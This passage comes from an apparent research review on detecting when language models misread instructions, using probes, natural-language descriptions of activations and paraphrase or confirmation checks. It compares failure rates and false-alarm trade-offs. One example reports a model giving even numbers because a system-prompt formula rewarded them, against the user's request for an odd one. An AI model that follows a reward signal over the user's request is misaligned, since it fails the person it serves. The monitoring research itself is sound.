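The probe reached an AUC of 0.74 to 0.88 on new writing tasks with familiar types of constraint, using the model's internal state before it answered. The AUC fell to between 0.50 and 0.56, close to guessing, when the type of constraint was absent from the probe's training data. Training on 25 types instead of five did not help. Heo and colleagues conclude that no single direction corresponds to following instructions in general.

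Even the better scores may partly reflect how difficult each type of constraint is. Suppose a model complies with 90 of 100 requests to include certain words but only 30 of 100 requests to avoid them. A probe that recognises only the type of request would have an AUC of 0.81 without detecting anything about individual failures. Compliance also varied by type in the real data. Phi-3-mini, which had the highest AUC, complied with every request of one type. If the scores pool all five types, as the description suggests, calculating the AUC within each type would show how much of the result comes from these differences in difficulty.

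Adding the probe's direction to the model's state raised compliance by 2 to 6 percentage points, while random directions lowered it. The direction therefore seems to have a small effect on behaviour.

Heo and colleagues also report that the direction is more closely tied to phrasing than to the familiarity of the task or the difficulty of the constraint. They took 20 prompts that told the model to avoid certain words, wrote five rewordings of each, and averaged the resulting states. The shift from the original state to this average aligned better with the probe's direction than the shifts produced by a more familiar task or an easier constraint. This is weak evidence because it covers one type of constraint in two Llama-2 models, and the comparison didn't test whether the rewordings changed how often the models complied.

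Some of the rewordings may not be true paraphrases. In the published example, the original asks for "keywords such as" four given words, while the rewording joins them with "or", which could mean one is enough.

Failures in this study are also usually not misreadings. In one case, the model performed the right task, writing a résumé, but included only one of the three required keywords. To detect misreadings, researchers would have to train the probe on labels that record which task the model performed, and those are much harder to collect than the results of a keyword check.

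These models are now old, and newer studies have refined the method. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) also uses states from before the answer. It selects a probe by searching over layers and over the token positions between the instruction and the answer, then evaluates only that probe on the test data, once, so the choice of layer does not inflate the score. It also includes a baseline that uses only the prompt's word count, which is useful because longer requests are probably harder and a probe could be measuring length. Format is another possible confound, which *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) raises for probes meant to detect how a model reasons.

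*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) studies prompts that leave a classification task underspecified. The models gave the permitted labels their highest logits when the prompt contained an instruction or demonstrations. Low logits for all the permitted labels could therefore be a sign that the prompt is unclear, and they take little compute to check. But a model that has confidently misread a clear request might not show this sign.

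### Translating the state into words

A description of the task would be more useful than an alarm because it could show what the model has mistaken the request for. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, introduced a way to produce such descriptions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model to work together:

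1. Insert an internal state from the original model into the first copy, in place of a token's vector. This copy writes a description of the state.
2. Give only the description to the second copy, which tries to reconstruct the state.
3. Reward the first copy when the reconstruction is close to the original, and train the second to reconstruct more accurately.

The reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the states. A related tool, named an activation oracle by Karvonen and colleagues, answers questions about a state. A user could ask it what task the model is about to perform. Researchers train oracles on questions whose answers they know from the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see this as a limitation, because the oracle must generalise from a narrow set of examples.

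A person or another model could detect a misreading by comparing a description of the model's internal state with the request. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give an example that comes close to this. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. In five conversations, descriptions of the model's states mentioned the reply's language well before the reply began, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The model seemed to have classified the user as a non-native English speaker. The researchers then found training examples that paired translated English prompts with replies in the original language, which supported this explanation.

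Descriptions might also distinguish a misread instruction from one the model deliberately disregarded. In another test, a user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number. The descriptions referred to the reward and to both kinds of answer, so the model had apparently understood the request. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with states reconstructed from the edited text, it gave odd numbers more often. This suggests the descriptions captured something that affected the answer.

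Both examples are encouraging, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false claims about the prompt in the descriptions, and this rate stayed roughly constant during training. Claims about general themes were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred across several tokens were more likely to be true. The lower reliability of details is a problem for detecting misreadings, which can depend on a detail such as whether the earliest date goes first or last. Chen (2026) reports in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that further training made descriptions better at predicting behaviour but also added more unsupported details.

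A description can be accurate about the prompt and still show nothing about how the model read it. Bazzani and Mossing (2026) point out in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* that the first copy could earn its reward by repeating the prompt word for word. If the model is about to give synonyms after a request for antonyms, a description that repeats the request would mention antonyms and would not show the error. Such a description would identify the state without explaining it, which is the objection in the title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026).

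Bazzani and Mossing tested whether a description of a model's internal state could be used to identify why it made a mistake, though they did not test misread instructions. They gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, another model judged from the description whether the mark had caused the error. Changes to the training method that improved most of their other scores did not improve this one, and neither did training beyond the first 100 steps.

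They suggest that the states may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. They cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several methods based on internal states, including these descriptions, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. That is discouraging for any detector that examines a single run. A detector that runs every paraphrase has more information, because it observes the effect of each edit instead of predicting it.

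Descriptions of a model's internal states should also be compared with what a stronger model can detect from the text alone. Qwen3-8B identified an essay writer's native language more accurately from descriptions of its own states than from the essay, but Claude Opus 4.8, reading the essay itself, was much more accurate than Qwen. Similarly, a stronger model might notice a misread instruction just by comparing the request with the answer.

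The method also takes a lot of compute. To train the version for Qwen3-8B, Bazzani and Mossing generated 2,048 descriptions in each of 500 rounds, just over a million in all. Once trained, a detector might need only one description at the end of each prompt, but users who trust only the claims that recur across tokens will need several.

### The effect of rare misreadings

Even an accurate detector would raise many false alarms if misreadings are rare. In an invented example, a model misreads 2% of 10,000 requests, and the detector catches 90% of the misreadings but also flags 5% of the other requests. It would correctly flag 180 requests and wrongly flag 490.

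| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Read correctly | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 alarms, or 27%, are real misreadings. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1.8%.

This hypothetical detector is also much better than the probes of Heo and colleagues. If the scores for both kinds of request are normally distributed with equal spread, its AUC would be about 0.98. With an AUC of 0.80 and the same false-alarm rate, it would catch only about 65 of the 200 misreadings, and 12% of its alarms would be correct.

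Published scores can hide this problem, because researchers often test detectors on data in which failures are common. Abdelnabi and colleagues used equal numbers of clean documents and documents with inserted instructions. The models Heo and colleagues tested failed on 29% to 43% of prompts. When failures are rarer, a detector's AUC stays the same, but a larger share of its alarms are false.

Whether 27% is good enough depends on what the system does after an alarm. It would be far too low if the system refused every flagged request. If the system asked the user a short question instead, it would catch 180 misreadings by asking 670 questions, which could be worthwhile before an agent deletes files or sends an email.

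### Checking without internal states

Another option is to run the paraphrases and compare the answers. This takes more computation than comparing internal states, but it shows whether the wording changes what the model does. It works well for short answers, such as a category or a number, but it is harder for essays, because two good essays can differ in almost every sentence. Like comparing states, it can't detect when a model misreads every paraphrase in the same way, because the wrong answers will be consistent.

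Asking the user avoids this problem because the user knows what they meant. The model could restate the task in one sentence and wait for confirmation. In the example with the dates, "I'll list them from earliest to latest" would reveal the mistake. Questions take up the user's time, though, and people may start approving restatements without reading them. Confirmation would also miss cases where the model restates the task correctly and then does something else.

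Both checks work on closed models, whose activations outsiders cannot read. Only the company that runs such a model, or someone it gives access to, could use any of the four internal detectors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could examine Claude because they work at Anthropic. They also released trained versions of their tool for open models so that other researchers could use it. Outsiders can still question a closed model about its answers, and *Predicting the Performance of Black-box LLMs through Follow-up Queries* (2025) uses such questions to predict how well a model will perform.
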